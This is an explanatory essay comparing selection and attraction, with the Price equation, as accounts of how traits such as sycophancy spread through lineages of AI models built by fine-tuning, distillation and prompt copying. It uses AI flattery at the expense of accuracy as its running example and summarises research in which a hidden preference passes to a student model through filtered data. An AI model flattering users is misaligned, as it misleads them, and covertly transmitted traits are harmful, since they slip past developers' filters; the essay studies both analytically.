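# Selection and attraction as explanations of how AI traits change: rivals or complements?

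## What do selection and attraction mean for a population of AI systems?

Selection and attraction are two explanations of how a trait becomes common in a population whose members arise by copying. Both come from the study of human culture, where researchers use them to explain why some stories, techniques and habits last for centuries while others vanish. They apply to AI because developers often make a new system from an older one by training the older system further, training another system on its outputs, or reusing its instructions. Each of these steps can pass a trait on or change it.

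Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose that most chat assistants flatter users today and that few did two years ago. Selection would explain the change if developers kept and copied flattering assistants more often than blunt ones, because users came back to the flattering ones, and every copy behaved exactly like its original. Attraction would explain it if developers copied both kinds equally often, but copying made each new assistant a little more flattering than the one before it.

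Suppose 20 of 100 assistants flatter. Under selection, each flattering assistant might leave two faithful copies and each blunt one a single faithful copy, so the next generation would have 40 flatterers among 120, or a third. Under attraction, every assistant might leave one copy, with a quarter of the blunt assistants' copies coming out flattering, so the next generation would have 40 flatterers among 100. If no assistants flattered at the start, selection would leave the share at zero however large the copying advantage of flattery, because there would be no flatterers to copy. Attraction would still produce 25 flatterers among the next 100 assistants.

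### The terms

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes a population as a collection of fairly independent items of different types, in which the share of each type changes over time. The items can be organisms, stories or AI systems, though it is debatable whether the right item in the AI case is a whole model, a prompt or a single answer. A trait is a feature on which the items differ, such as how much an assistant flatters, and a variant is one form of the trait, such as flattering or not flattering. One system descends from another if the older system supplied something used to make the newer one. The older system is the parent, the newer one is the child, and a line of parents and children is a lineage.

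Fitness is the number of copies or descendants a member of the population leaves relative to the others. An assistant that developers copy constantly because it is small and cheap to run has high fitness even if its answers are poor.

According to Claidière and his co-authors, selection requires variation, heritability (children resemble their parents) and differences in fitness. Without any one of these, selection stops. If all assistants flatter equally, there are no differences to select among. If children do not resemble their parents, a flattering assistant with many children does not pass on its flattery. If all assistants leave the same number of copies, the share of each variant stays the same. Selection changes how common a variant is without changing the variant itself. When a variant leaves more copies purely by chance, biologists call this drift.

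Attraction is change that occurs when copies tend to differ from their originals in the same direction. If copying errors make assistants blunter as often as they make them more flattering, the average stays roughly the same. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, excludes such random distortions from attraction because they do not push culture one way or another in the long run.

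### Where the two explanations come from

The idea that culture evolves dates back to Darwin, who thought that the survival of some words over others was literally natural selection. A quantitative theory came much later, in books by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985). Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) describe in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* how these writers borrowed the mathematics of population genetics, which works out how events in individual lives add up over many generations, and replaced the biological assumptions that do not fit culture. For example, children get their genes only from their parents, but they get their habits from parents, unrelated elders, friends and broadcasters who reach thousands of people at once.

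Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman used a mathematical model to study why Italian women in the nineteenth century went from having about five children on average to about two. Had daughters learned their preferred family size only from their mothers, the preference for large families would have prevailed, since women who held it had more daughters to teach. So the preference for small families must have passed between women who were not mother and daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* entry adds a less obvious result from the model, that learning from peers is still not enough if women simply adopt the most common preference around them. They must be disposed to adopt the small-family preference while it is still rare.

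Two concepts from Boyd and Richerson recur throughout the later debate. Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it is. For example, parents who choose the baby name they like best from those already in use make that name more common without altering it. In guided variation, individuals improve a trait through their own learning and pass on the improved version to learners who favour no variant over another. Acerbi and Mesoudi count content bias as a kind of selection and guided variation as clearly not one, although Boyd and Richerson have been reluctant to speak of "cultural selection" and prefer "biased transmission".

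Lo and Zhao (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a theoretical paper on AI. They compare a "Darwinian" population, in which inherited behaviours are fixed and better-adapted lineages outgrow the rest, with a "Lamarckian" one, in which members also learn and pass on what they learn. They prove that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start, and that inherited learning removes this dependence. The invented assistants behave in the same way. With double copying for flatterers, the odds of flattery double each generation, so flatterers take ten generations to become a majority from one in a thousand and twenty from one in a million. With the leaning copying process, the blunt assistants shrink by a quarter each generation, and flatterers are a majority by the third generation from either starting point. These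 results concern very simple populations and do not settle which process is at work in any real one.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber set out the idea of attraction in his book *Explaining Culture*, and Sperber (1996), in *Author’s presentation of Explaining Culture*, summarises the argument. He argues that when people hear a story and tell it again, they reconstruct it from memory, expectation and purpose. Exact replication sometimes occurs, but he treats it as a limiting case in which the amount of transformation is zero. He therefore rejects the view, which he associates with Richard Dawkins and others, that culture is a set of units that replicate with occasional variations and changes mainly through selection among those variations.

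If every retelling changes a story, we need to explain why *Cinderella* is still recognisable. Sperber describes a space of possible versions, through which a story moves a little with each telling. In some places the changes are small and tend to cancel out, so versions gather there. He called these places attractors. One teller may forget the pumpkin coach, but it is memorable, so other tellers are likely to keep it or put it back. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a student taking lecture notes who writes a word correctly instead of copying the lecturer's spelling mistake. The correct spelling survives the mistake because students already know how to spell.

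Morin compares the process to a defective photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than its original. If someone copies a written note, then copies the copy, and so on, the page eventually turns entirely black. From then on, every copy matches its original. Someone who saw only these later copies could reasonably conclude that the machine worked properly, when it accurately copies only black pages.

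The analogy helps distinguish how faithfully traits are copied now from the process that produced them. In the invented population whose copying process leans toward flattery, all or very nearly all assistants eventually flatter, and from then on every copy matches its parent. An engineer who arrived late and compared parents with children would find excellent fidelity and might look for users who had rewarded flattery. Morin also concludes that the same mechanism can preserve one input and badly distort another. He therefore resists treating attraction as another name for guided variation, in which individual learning and copying from others are separate steps.

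Some attraction theorists, including Claidière and Sperber, use "attraction" for any directional change in culture, with selection as a special case. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this the extended sense. Attraction contrasts with selection only in the narrow sense, which is change through transformation in copying.

The word "attractor" is even easier to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an engineering problem with only a few workable solutions can produce an attractor whatever anyone's tastes are, so the word does not mean something that people find attractive. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, it has a broader meaning, covering any state or set of states towards which a system settles, and selection can produce one. If *x* is the share of flatterers among the invented assistants, double copying of flatterers turns *x* into 2*x*/(1 + *x*) in the next generation,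 while the leaning copying process turns it into *x* + (1 − *x*)/4. Both formulas move *x* towards 1 from any starting share above zero. Universal flattery is therefore an attractor in the dynamical-systems sense in both cases, even though no copy in the first case ever differed from its original. So a report that a population of AI systems "has an attractor" leaves open whether attraction in Sperber's sense played any part.

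### How one AI system descends from another

Human culture passes through minds, while AI systems inherit traits by several routes. These routes differ in what the new system receives, what can change along the way, and who decides which earlier system to copy.

Fine-tuning is the route that most resembles biological descent. A developer takes an existing model and trains it further on a smaller body of data. The new model, or child, inherits its parent's parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and the further training shifts them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines the resulting family tree as one whose root is a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, and in which every other model has exactly one parent, whose parameters it started from. Developers also merge models, which gives a child two or more parents, but this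 is much rarer. Anyone who can obtain a model's parameters can decide to copy them, which means the company that owns it if the model is closed, and anybody with the hardware if it is open.

Openly released models are numerous enough to study as a population. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. Fitness differences are easy to see there. One base model from IBM had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own, and one of those two left far more offspring than the other.

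Laufer and his co-authors also found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other, on average, more than they resemble the parent. If fine-tuning changed traits at random, each child should resemble the parent more than its sibling. Fine-tuning therefore seems to move children away from their parents in similar directions, as attraction would. However, the traits are entries in each model's public description, such as its licence, language and task, and the study did not measure how the models behave. A developer may also train several versions and upload only the best, in which case what looks like a single act of copying includes some selection. One of the trends does look like a simple case of attraction. About 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues trace to the software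 packages that developers use for fine-tuning. If they are right, the software adds its own text to each child's documentation, whatever the parent's documentation looked like.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's parameters, and the developer chooses the teacher and decides which outputs to keep. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a trait can pass to the student even when it does not show in those outputs. They instructed a teacher to favour owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, kept only plainly formatted numbers, and trained a student on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

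This result is about heredity, because the students became more like their particular teacher. Students of a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift, so training on numbers does not by itself make models favour owls. Selection needs children to resemble their parents, and this kind of transmission can produce that resemblance even when a developer believes that the filter has removed the trait. In these experiments on language models, transmission depended on the teacher and student having the same base model or closely matched ones. More recent work by Draganov and colleagues, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), suggests that traits can also pass between different models if the teacher's outputs answer a broad enough range of queries. Both the developer's filter and the student's starting point therefore affect how a trait changes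 in distillation.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before any user writes to it. Two assistants with identical parameters can behave quite differently if their prompts differ, so a developer who copies a successful prompt creates a descendant without training anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population whose agents inherited traits only through their prompts. Twenty agents, all running on the same Anthropic model, answered arithmetic problems for simulated money. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and a language model rewrote that parent's prompt "with variation" to make the replacement.

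In this design, selection enters through the profit rule, which determines which agents are copied, and attraction can enter through the rewriting model, which may have leanings of its own. To measure those leanings, the experimenters added a neutral condition that kept the same copying and rewriting but chose the parents and the agents to remove purely at random. Outside the laboratory, whoever reuses a prompt decides whether to change it. If that person pastes it in word for word, the prompt stays the same, and the copy is about as faithful as possible for as long as the underlying model also stays the same.

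Agents can also pass text, such as a summary, advice or a plan, directly to one another. The receiving agent inherits the text and alters it by reading and rewriting it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), by Perez and colleagues, studies the simplest case, a transmission chain in which each model produces its own version of the previous model's output. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced this method in 1932 with human participants. Every text in the chain has exactly one successor, so no agent chooses which text to copy and fitness is equal by design. Any consistent drift in the texts must therefore come from the rewriting.

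Other arrangements do include selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game over several generations, and the instructions for each new agent included the strategies of the agents that survived the previous generation. They expect the same kind of selection among deployed agents, because users and organisations will favour those that do their tasks well. Some evidence suggests that instructions transmit less from one model to another than distillation does. When Cloud and colleagues had a small OpenAI model read the owl teacher's numbers in its prompt, without training on them, its choice of animals stayed at the baseline. If that holds more widely, a hidden preference like this would not pass between agents that only read each other's messages, unless a developer later used the messages as training data.

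## Do the two explanations exclude each other?

Selection and attraction could both act on the twenty agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market without contradiction. Yet researchers on human culture have debated for decades whether culture changes mainly through selection or attraction. There is an argument that they need not choose.

The change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term.

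Premise 2: Selection belongs to the selection term and attraction to the transmission term.

Premise 3: Both terms can differ from zero in the same population at the same time.

Conclusion: Evidence that one process is at work is not evidence against the other.

### The Price equation

The split in Premise 1 comes from the theorist George Price, who published it in 1970. Deriving it takes only a little algebra. Suppose that each model in a population has a flattery score *z*. Let *w* be the number of descendants it leaves, and let *d* be the average amount by which those descendants score above it. The scores of one model's descendants then add up to *w*(*z* + *d*). Adding these totals over all parents and dividing by the number of descendants gives the new average:

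new average = sum of *w*(*z* + *d*) ÷ sum of *w*

Now let *r* be a model's relative fitness, which is its own *w* divided by the average *w*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of parents turns it into an average over parents:

new average = average of *rz* + average of *rd*

The old average is simply the average of *z*. Subtracting it from both sides gives the change:

change = (average of *rz* − average of *z*) + average of *rd*

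Because *r* always averages 1, the bracket equals the average of *rz* minus the average of *r* times the average of *z*. Statisticians call this quantity the covariance of *r* and *z*, and it measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So:

change = cov(*r*, *z*) + average of *rd*

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if the more flattering models leave more descendants, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if flattery and the number of descendants are unrelated. The average of *rd* is the transmission term. It measures how far descendants differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more descendants. *Cultural selection* (Lewens, 2024) uses this form of the equation. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) uses an equivalent form that leaves the average fitness on the left-hand side.

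In an invented example, four models score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for flattery, an average of 0.5. In history A, they leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 descendants respectively, and each descendant scores 0.05 above its parent. In history B, each model leaves one descendant, which scores 0.2 above its parent. The table compares the two histories.

| Parent's score | Descendants in A | Their scores | Descendants in B | Their scores |
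|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.85, 0.85 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Average 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

In history A the average number of descendants is 1, so *r* equals *w*. The average of *rz* is (0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 4, or 0.65. Subtracting the old average of 0.5 leaves a selection term of 0.15. The transmission term is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) ÷ 4, or 0.05. The two terms add up to the rise from 0.5 to 0.7. In history B every model has the same fitness, so the selection term is zero and transmission accounts for the whole rise of 0.2.

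The two terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose the models leave the same numbers of descendants as in history A, but each descendant scores 0.15 below its parent. The average then stays at 0.5, because selection adds 0.15 and transmission subtracts 0.15. An average can therefore stay the same even when both processes are strong.

Nettle gives a larger example, a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. The trait is how unpredictable a song is. In one version, singers of elaborate songs win prestige and attract more pupils, so selection favours elaborate songs. But the pupils forget some of the surprising turns and replace them with more obvious ones, and songs become steadily simpler despite this selection. Both terms are far from zero throughout, as Premise 3 requires.

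*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) shows that selection and attraction can work in the same direction. In its model, a trait ranges from 0 to 100. Each newcomer learns it from either the person with the highest value or a person chosen at random, then alters it, either randomly or with an upward bias. Either the preference for high values or the upward bias is enough to drive the population to the top of the scale, and they can also do so together. Mesoudi concludes that the two processes are neither mutually exclusive nor a dichotomy.

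How often both terms matter outside a simulation probably depends on how copying works. Nettle notes that the transmission term is usually close to zero in genetics, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes, and mutations are random with respect to function. He expects transmission to matter much more in culture, because people usually copy while doing something else, and they can pick up another person's idea only by perceiving and interpreting that person's behaviour.

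AI systems fall on both sides of this contrast. Copying a parameter file or pasting a prompt word for word works the same way whatever the content, as DNA replication does. Distillation and rewriting are indirect in Nettle's sense, since the new system or text derives from the old one's outputs. Fine-tuning begins with an exact copy and then changes it, so any transmission term must come from the further training. Selection alone should therefore explain more about prompts that people paste unchanged than about prompts that a language model rewrites.

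### What the equation requires

The equation is true by algebra, so it predicts nothing. Nettle accepts that it is a tautology but defends it as a useful way to rewrite a change that has already happened, because the total change alone does not show whether selection contributed. The terms may be quite different in the next generation. If attraction makes all AI models equally flattering, for instance, no differences in flattery remain for selection to act on. The equation therefore cannot show which process determines the outcome over many generations. That requires a theoretical model of how fitness and copying behave.

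To calculate the terms, an investigator must know which descendants came from which parents and must be able to measure the trait in both generations. Lewens adds the assumption that nobody enters the population from outside. For AI this assumption often fails, because developers also train base models from scratch. Suppose that a new base model with a score of 0.9 joins the four descendants in history A. The average is now 0.74, and 0.04 of the rise belongs to neither selection nor transmission. (If the new model's training data included text from the older models, one could argue that it descends from them after all.)

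The equation does not require new models descended from old ones, however. It can also handle a fixed list of products that companies keep, drop and update. As Lewens explains, Price wanted a general account of selection that would apply to shopping as well as to breeding. When a shopper keeps some apples and rejects others, each apple kept counts as its own descendant. If the apples then rot, that change goes into the transmission term. In the same way, a chatbot that its developer keeps in service can count as its own descendant, and an update that makes it more flattering goes into the transmission term.

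### Does attraction belong to the transmission term?

Premise 2 is much less secure than the other two. *Price's equation made clear* describes *transmission* as an umbrella term for all change that does not come from changes in the frequencies of things, and attraction is only one source of such change. Suppose a laboratory scores flattery with an automated judge and replaces it with a stricter one between two generations. Exact copies of the old models will get higher flattery scores than the originals did. The difference goes into the transmission term, even though copying did not change the models.

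Mesoudi gives a more technical warning in a footnote, crediting F. J. Weissing. Strictly, the transmission term measures transformation alone only if selection is very weak and a variant's success does not depend on how common it is. To support this, Mesoudi treats fitness itself as the trait. The selection term is then the covariance of fitness with itself, which is a variance and cannot be negative. If the transmission term were always zero, average fitness could never fall. In nature it sometimes does, so the transmission term must sometimes be negative even when genes are passed on faithfully.

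Suppose a blunt assistant gains many users because all its rivals flatter. Developers copy it, and the copies behave exactly as it does, but they now compete with each other for the users who like bluntness. Each copy therefore leaves fewer descendants than its parent did. Crowding causes this shortfall, but if fitness is the trait being studied, the shortfall appears as a transmission effect.

The transmission term for flattery does not always contain such effects. If the laboratory measures flattery the same way each time, and the score depends only on the model, crowding cannot change the score. But the term still gives more weight to parents with more descendants. Suppose that only the descendants of the 0.8 model score above their parent, by 0.1 each. In history A, where that model leaves two of the four descendants, the transmission term is 0.05. If every model left one descendant,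 it would be 0.025. Copies tend to differ from that parent by the same amount in both cases, but selection has doubled the effect on the average. Mesoudi cites such complications as his reason for modelling selection and transformation directly instead of basing his analysis on the Price equation.

Lewens's more damaging objection is that attraction can also be part of the selection term. He imagines popular bakers who invent a technique for light cakes, and obscure bakers who invent one for heavy cakes. All their followers end up with the same technique as their heroes, and since the popular bakers have more followers, the average cake becomes lighter. The followers may have copied every movement from videos, or they may only have been inspired and worked out a technique for themselves. In this second version, talented followers admire talented bakers and have the skill to reinvent the better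 technique. Every follower matches his or her hero in both versions, so the transmission term is zero and the whole change counts as selection.

Lewens thinks this is a mistake in the second version, a "false positive" for selection, because the outcome owed much to the followers' own abilities. He counts both techniques as attractors because they are easy to devise, which helps to explain why followers matched their heroes at all. The same mental habits can make copies match some originals and differ from others. Lewens reports that some attraction theorists, including Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (2018), refuse to equate attraction with the transmission term for this reason.

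An investigator could tell the two versions apart by giving the followers a different hero. A follower who copies every movement would make heavy cakes after watching an obscure baker, whereas a talented follower who only needs inspiration would still make light ones. This takes an experiment, because the Price equation does not include what would have happened with a different parent. Cloud and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they compared the owl teacher's students with those of an uninstructed teacher, and it showed that the students would not have reinvented the preference on their own.

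A single preference, such as a taste for disgust, can also act through both selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss a study by Eriksson and Coultas in which people passed on stories that were more or less disgusting. When participants retold a story from memory, the disgusting parts survived better than the rest. When participants instead chose which stories to read and pass on unaltered, they again favoured the disgusting ones. Acerbi and Mesoudi classify the retelling as attraction and the choosing as selection.

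The equation's two terms, selection and transmission, separate two ways a trait can become more common, but a single cause can act in both ways. Users' liking for flattery, for example, might lead a developer to keep the more flattering of two models, which is selection. It might also lead the developer to train a model on users' ratings, which could make the new version more flattering than the old, and that change is transmission. So if half of a rise in flattery were due to selection and half to transmission, this would not show that two separate causes were at work.

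The selection term is also hard to apply to culture, because it can be unclear who descends from whom. Lewens imagines two inventors. Outgoing Oswald has a mediocre gadget that everybody sees, while Shy Simon has an excellent one that nobody notices. People see Oswald's gadget, think they could do much better, and independently build gadgets just like Simon's. If these people count as Oswald's descendants, the equation shows intense selection for a gadget that impressed nobody and a huge transmission effect in the opposite direction. But they can hardly count as Simon's descendants, because his gadget did not influence them.

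El Mouden and colleagues, who adapted the Price equation to culture, define cultural fitness as influence, which includes both how many people learn from an individual and how strongly that individual affects their traits. Lewens replies that this definition mixes the number of descendants with their resemblance to the parent, and that the equation works only if these are separate. In his view, researchers can either speak of cultural selection more loosely than the equation allows, or use the equation only where they can count descendants without first checking whom those descendants resemble.

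Fine-tuned models appear to meet this stricter standard. A child model starts from its parent's parameters, even if it later behaves very differently, so an investigator with the training records can identify the parent without looking at flattery. An agent that reads a hundred messages and then writes one is more like the people who saw Oswald's gadget. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) offers a version of the equation in which parenthood comes in degrees. This removes the need to name one parent, but someone must still decide what degree of parenthood to assign to each message.

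Selection and attraction are still compatible. If attraction sometimes keeps copies faithful, and selection depends on copies resembling their parents, then attraction can even make selection possible. But we can't neatly assign one process to each term. A large transmission term does not prove that attraction is at work, and attraction can still be at work when the term is zero, as with Morin's photocopier once its pages are black.

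### Narrow and extended attraction

Even as an approximation, Premise 2 makes sense only if *attraction* has its narrow meaning, because in the extended sense selection is itself a form of attraction. Two people could study history A, agree about every model and every descendant, and still report different amounts of attraction. The amount is 0.05 in the narrow sense and 0.2 in the extended sense, which includes 0.15 from selection.

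Claidière and colleagues defend the extended sense with an "evolutionary causal matrix", a table with one row and one column for each variant. Each cell gives the average number of additional items of the column's variant that result from one item of the row's variant. If only the cells on the diagonal matter, every variant produces its own kind and the table describes ordinary selection. The other cells describe variants that produce or suppress different variants. Selection is therefore a special case of what the table can describe, and they think the useful question is what part of attraction, if any, is due to selection.

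One example is the word "data" in an English-speaking community that has borrowed it from Latin. Each utterance of the Latin-sounding "dar-ta" leads to five more of "dar-ta" and four of "day-ta", which suits English speech better. Each "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" and only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Both pronunciations produce the same number of copies of themselves, yet after 40 steps 86 per cent of utterances are "day-ta".

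The Price equation gives a different account of the same figures. If every utterance that results from another counts as its descendant, then "dar-ta" has 9 descendants and "day-ta" has 5.1, so selection works against "day-ta", the pronunciation that becomes more common. Once the shares have settled, the matrix implies a selection term of about −0.08 for the share of "day-ta" and a transmission term of about +0.08. Claidière and colleagues tie selection to the diagonal cells, which are equal here, so on their accounting selection favours neither pronunciation. Both accounts describe the same speech and the same outcome for the word, but they differ on whether a "day-ta" said after hearing "dar-ta" counts as a descendant of that "dar-ta".

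Acerbi and Mesoudi think that the extended sense adds little, because it covers what others already call cultural evolution. They also point out that Claidière and Sperber had treated selection and attraction as separate in earlier work. In their example, people first copy a light smoker's habits, which is selection, and then drift individually towards either no cigarettes or 25 a day, which is attraction. Mesoudi later dropped the word *attraction* as too ambiguous, in favour of "biased transformation". Lewens also prefers the narrow sense. He argues that if attraction covers everything that makes a variant more common, it even includes the prominence of the people who happen to have that variant.

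The case for the broader usage is stronger than this suggests. Scott-Phillips and colleagues define cultural attraction as "the probabilistic favoring of some types of items over others", and they insist that attractors do not cause anything. An attractor is a statistical summary, like a life expectancy, and researchers must still look for the factors that produced the pattern, which may lie in people's minds or in their surroundings. Someone who calls flattery an attractor in this sense is saying that it is common and stable, but not yet explaining why. "Selection or attraction?" is then a badly formed question, because it treats a possible explanation and the pattern to be explained as alternatives.

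*Four misunderstandings* also denies that attraction theory merely repeats other approaches in new words. In his reply, *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, the philosopher Andrew Buskell argues that the approach has an encompassing theory and some well-worked case studies, but lacks tools for producing models and hypotheses of intermediate generality. Heintz, Blancke and Scott-Phillips answered him in *Methods for studying cultural attraction*, which again describes attraction as a general process in which items spread through both differential reproduction and systematic transformation. Part of the difficulty is that the central term has never had one fixed meaning. Buskell's separate article *What are cultural attractors?* distinguishes four ways in which authors have used it.

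Acerbi has moved some way towards the attraction theorists. In a blog post five years after his article with Mesoudi, he grants that they are technically correct to treat faithful copying as a special case of attraction in which nothing is reconstructed. But he doubts that the more general theory is always more useful, and thinks this depends on what one wants to explain. That seems right. Somebody who wants to know why flattery became common among chatbots would have to distinguish a developer's choice between two models from a bias in the training process, and the extended sense of attraction covers both.

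### Rival theories and rival explanations of one case

Few defenders of selection or attraction as theories of culture now think that one excludes the other. Acerbi and Mesoudi find "no substantive incompatibility" between the two approaches beyond a difference in focus. They place faithful copying with selection at one end of a continuum and narrow attraction at the other, and treat where any particular tradition falls as an empirical question. Morin likewise says that attraction theory is entirely compatible with faithful copying and selection-like change, and that researchers must estimate the balance case by case.

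Morin disagrees with Acerbi and Mesoudi about what attraction is. They say that it seems identical to Boyd and Richerson's guided variation. Morin answers with the example of medieval scribes. Many of the mistakes in their manuscripts began as corrections, when a scribe tried to restore what he took to be the original spelling or meaning. Such attempts must often have succeeded. Scribes used the same knowledge of the language when they repaired a text as when they corrupted it, so preserving and altering were a single activity, whereas guided variation treats them as separate.

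The Price equation cannot show which of these views is right, because it uses only the net difference between parent and descendant. But the views can lead to different expectations. Suppose a language model rewrites prompts and tends to turn odd phrasing into ordinary phrasing. It would correct typing errors, but it might ruin prompts whose odd wording was deliberate. On Morin's view, the same tendency produces both results, so anyone who suppressed it to protect the unusual prompts should expect more typing errors to survive.

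Researchers also disagree about methods. Nettle thinks that forcing culture into a Darwinian template encourages researchers to overlook what people's minds do during transmission. Mesoudi notes that several writers conclude that the mathematical tools of population genetics do not suit culture because transformation is important. His own model is a counterexample of sorts, since it includes transformation and is still a model of a population. But he also says that researchers who emphasise selection have often played down transformation in practice, even though their founding texts include it. Researchers can accept the Price equation and still disagree about which of its terms deserves the most attention.

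Acerbi suspects that the groups also want to answer different questions. Many researchers who emphasise selection want to know what makes humans unusual among animals, and their answer is culture, while many attraction theorists want to know why some cultural traits succeed, given people and the world as they are. The groups also overlap. Lewens points out that Morin, a central attraction theorist, co-wrote the article by El Mouden and colleagues that applies the Price equation to culture. Acerbi (2025), in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, says that attraction theory has inspired much of his work, and describes culture as the result of both individual tendencies and population dynamics.

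Lewens argues that selection and attraction are more than compatible, because each can help to explain what the other does. He compares attraction with developmental biology, which studies why bodies produce some variations more readily than others. Selection can act only on the variations that arise, so biologists need to understand both selection and development to explain why a species adapted one way rather than another. Similarly, attraction could explain which cultural variants people readily produce.

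Attraction can also explain how one improvement leads to another, which people usually explain by selection. Lewens imagines two designs for a ship's compass, one of which both works better and is easier to figure out. People who see the better design reproduce it without careful copying, because it makes sense to them, and so it becomes common. If a third and still better design is easier to reach from this one, many more people now have a chance to discover it. Selection normally explains improvement by multiplying the starting points for the next advance, but in this example attraction multiplies them.

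But the two can compete as explanations of a single case. In history A the average rose by 0.2. If differences in the number of descendants account for 0.15, only 0.05 is left for transmission, so attraction can't have produced most of the rise. Once the total is known, evidence about the size of one term is always evidence about the size of the other. The compatibility argument therefore holds only for whether a process was at work at all, and even there, evidence for one process can weaken the case for the other. Rain and a street-cleaning lorry can both wet a street, but someone who sees a wet street and then learns that the lorry has been past has less reason than before to believe that it rained.

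The same reasoning can also support the other process. If the average rises by 0.2 and an investigator finds a selection term of 0.3, the transmission term must be −0.1. Strong selection is then evidence that copying lowers the average. Selection would also "explain" 150 per cent of the rise, so it is better to report the two amounts with their signs than as percentages. And since attraction can help to keep copies faithful, even exact amounts don't show how far the parents were responsible for what their descendants became. To find out, the investigator would have to give some of the descendants different parents.

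## When both are at work, which decides the outcome?

The Price equation cannot determine the long-run outcome, so researchers use models of copying. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) built the first formal model of this kind to include attraction. Surprisingly, the stronger attraction is in the model, the more completely selection determines the outcome.

Sperber and two other anthropologists, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, had argued that strong attractors swamp any influence of selection. In reply, Henrich and Boyd accepted, for the sake of argument, that people copy inaccurately and that their minds push ideas towards attractors, but they denied that attractors must therefore swamp selection.

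### Beliefs about the moon

Henrich and Boyd use the example of beliefs about the moon, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone at 0 thinks the moon is a conscious being with goals and moods, and someone at 1 thinks it is a big rock that obeys physical laws. Someone in between might think that physics governs the moon's path while its colour expresses its mood. But Henrich and Boyd suppose that mixed beliefs are harder to think than either pure belief, so learners tend to shift toward one end of the scale. The two ends are therefore attractors.

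In one simulation, 200 people each observe someone else at every step, infer that person's belief and adopt what they inferred. Beliefs have two attractors, 0 and 1, with the boundary between them at 0.6. A learner who observes someone below 0.6 infers a belief halfway between that person's and 0, while a learner who observes someone above 0.6 infers one halfway to 1. Over two steps, a belief of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and then 0.125, and a belief of 0.7 becomes 0.85 and then 0.925. Selection is much weaker. People closer to 1 attract more learners, perhaps because they are more successful, but the advantage is never more than 5 per cent.

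After a few steps almost everybody is close to 0 or 1. Attraction never carries a learner across the boundary, so learners always end up on the same side as the people they observed. They reproduce the side perfectly even while they distort the belief, and only selection (or chance) can then change how many people are on each side. If *p* is the share near 1, the share at the next step is

new *p* = 1.05*p* ÷ (1 + 0.05*p*)

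The same formula would apply if people copied two fixed beliefs without error and one had a 5 per cent advantage. The odds of believing in the rock rise by 5 per cent each step. Henrich and Boyd spread the starting beliefs evenly over the scale, so about 40 per cent of people begin above the boundary. Under the formula, a majority believe in the rock after 9 steps, and 99 per cent do after 103. Henrich and Boyd's simulations followed the formula closely.

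Henrich and Boyd also apply the idea to share-cropping contracts in Illinois. Nearly all of them split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor, although land quality varies widely. People may find simple ratios easier to remember than a ratio like 1.38 to 3.13, which would make the two common contracts attractors. If farmers who use one of these contracts do slightly better and others imitate them, that contract will spread.

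Acerbi and Mesoudi summarise the moon result as "selection trumps attraction". On their reading, the favoured belief wins however strong the other attractor is, as long as at least one person starts on its side. That is too strong for a finite population, where chance can eliminate the favoured belief. Henrich and Boyd found that this is more likely if the population is small, if selection is very weak, or if the boundary is so high that few people start above it. Suppose that only one person believes in the rock, and that the number of people who learn from each believer varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.05. The belief then dies out about 91 per cent of the time.

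### Claidière and Sperber's reply

In the moon model, selection favours a belief that is itself an attractor, and attraction is deterministic, so nobody ever crosses the boundary. The argument depends on both features, and critics have objected to both. In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) attribute the result to the deterministic view of attraction. They defend a probabilistic view and argue that selection and attraction then both affect where the population ends up.

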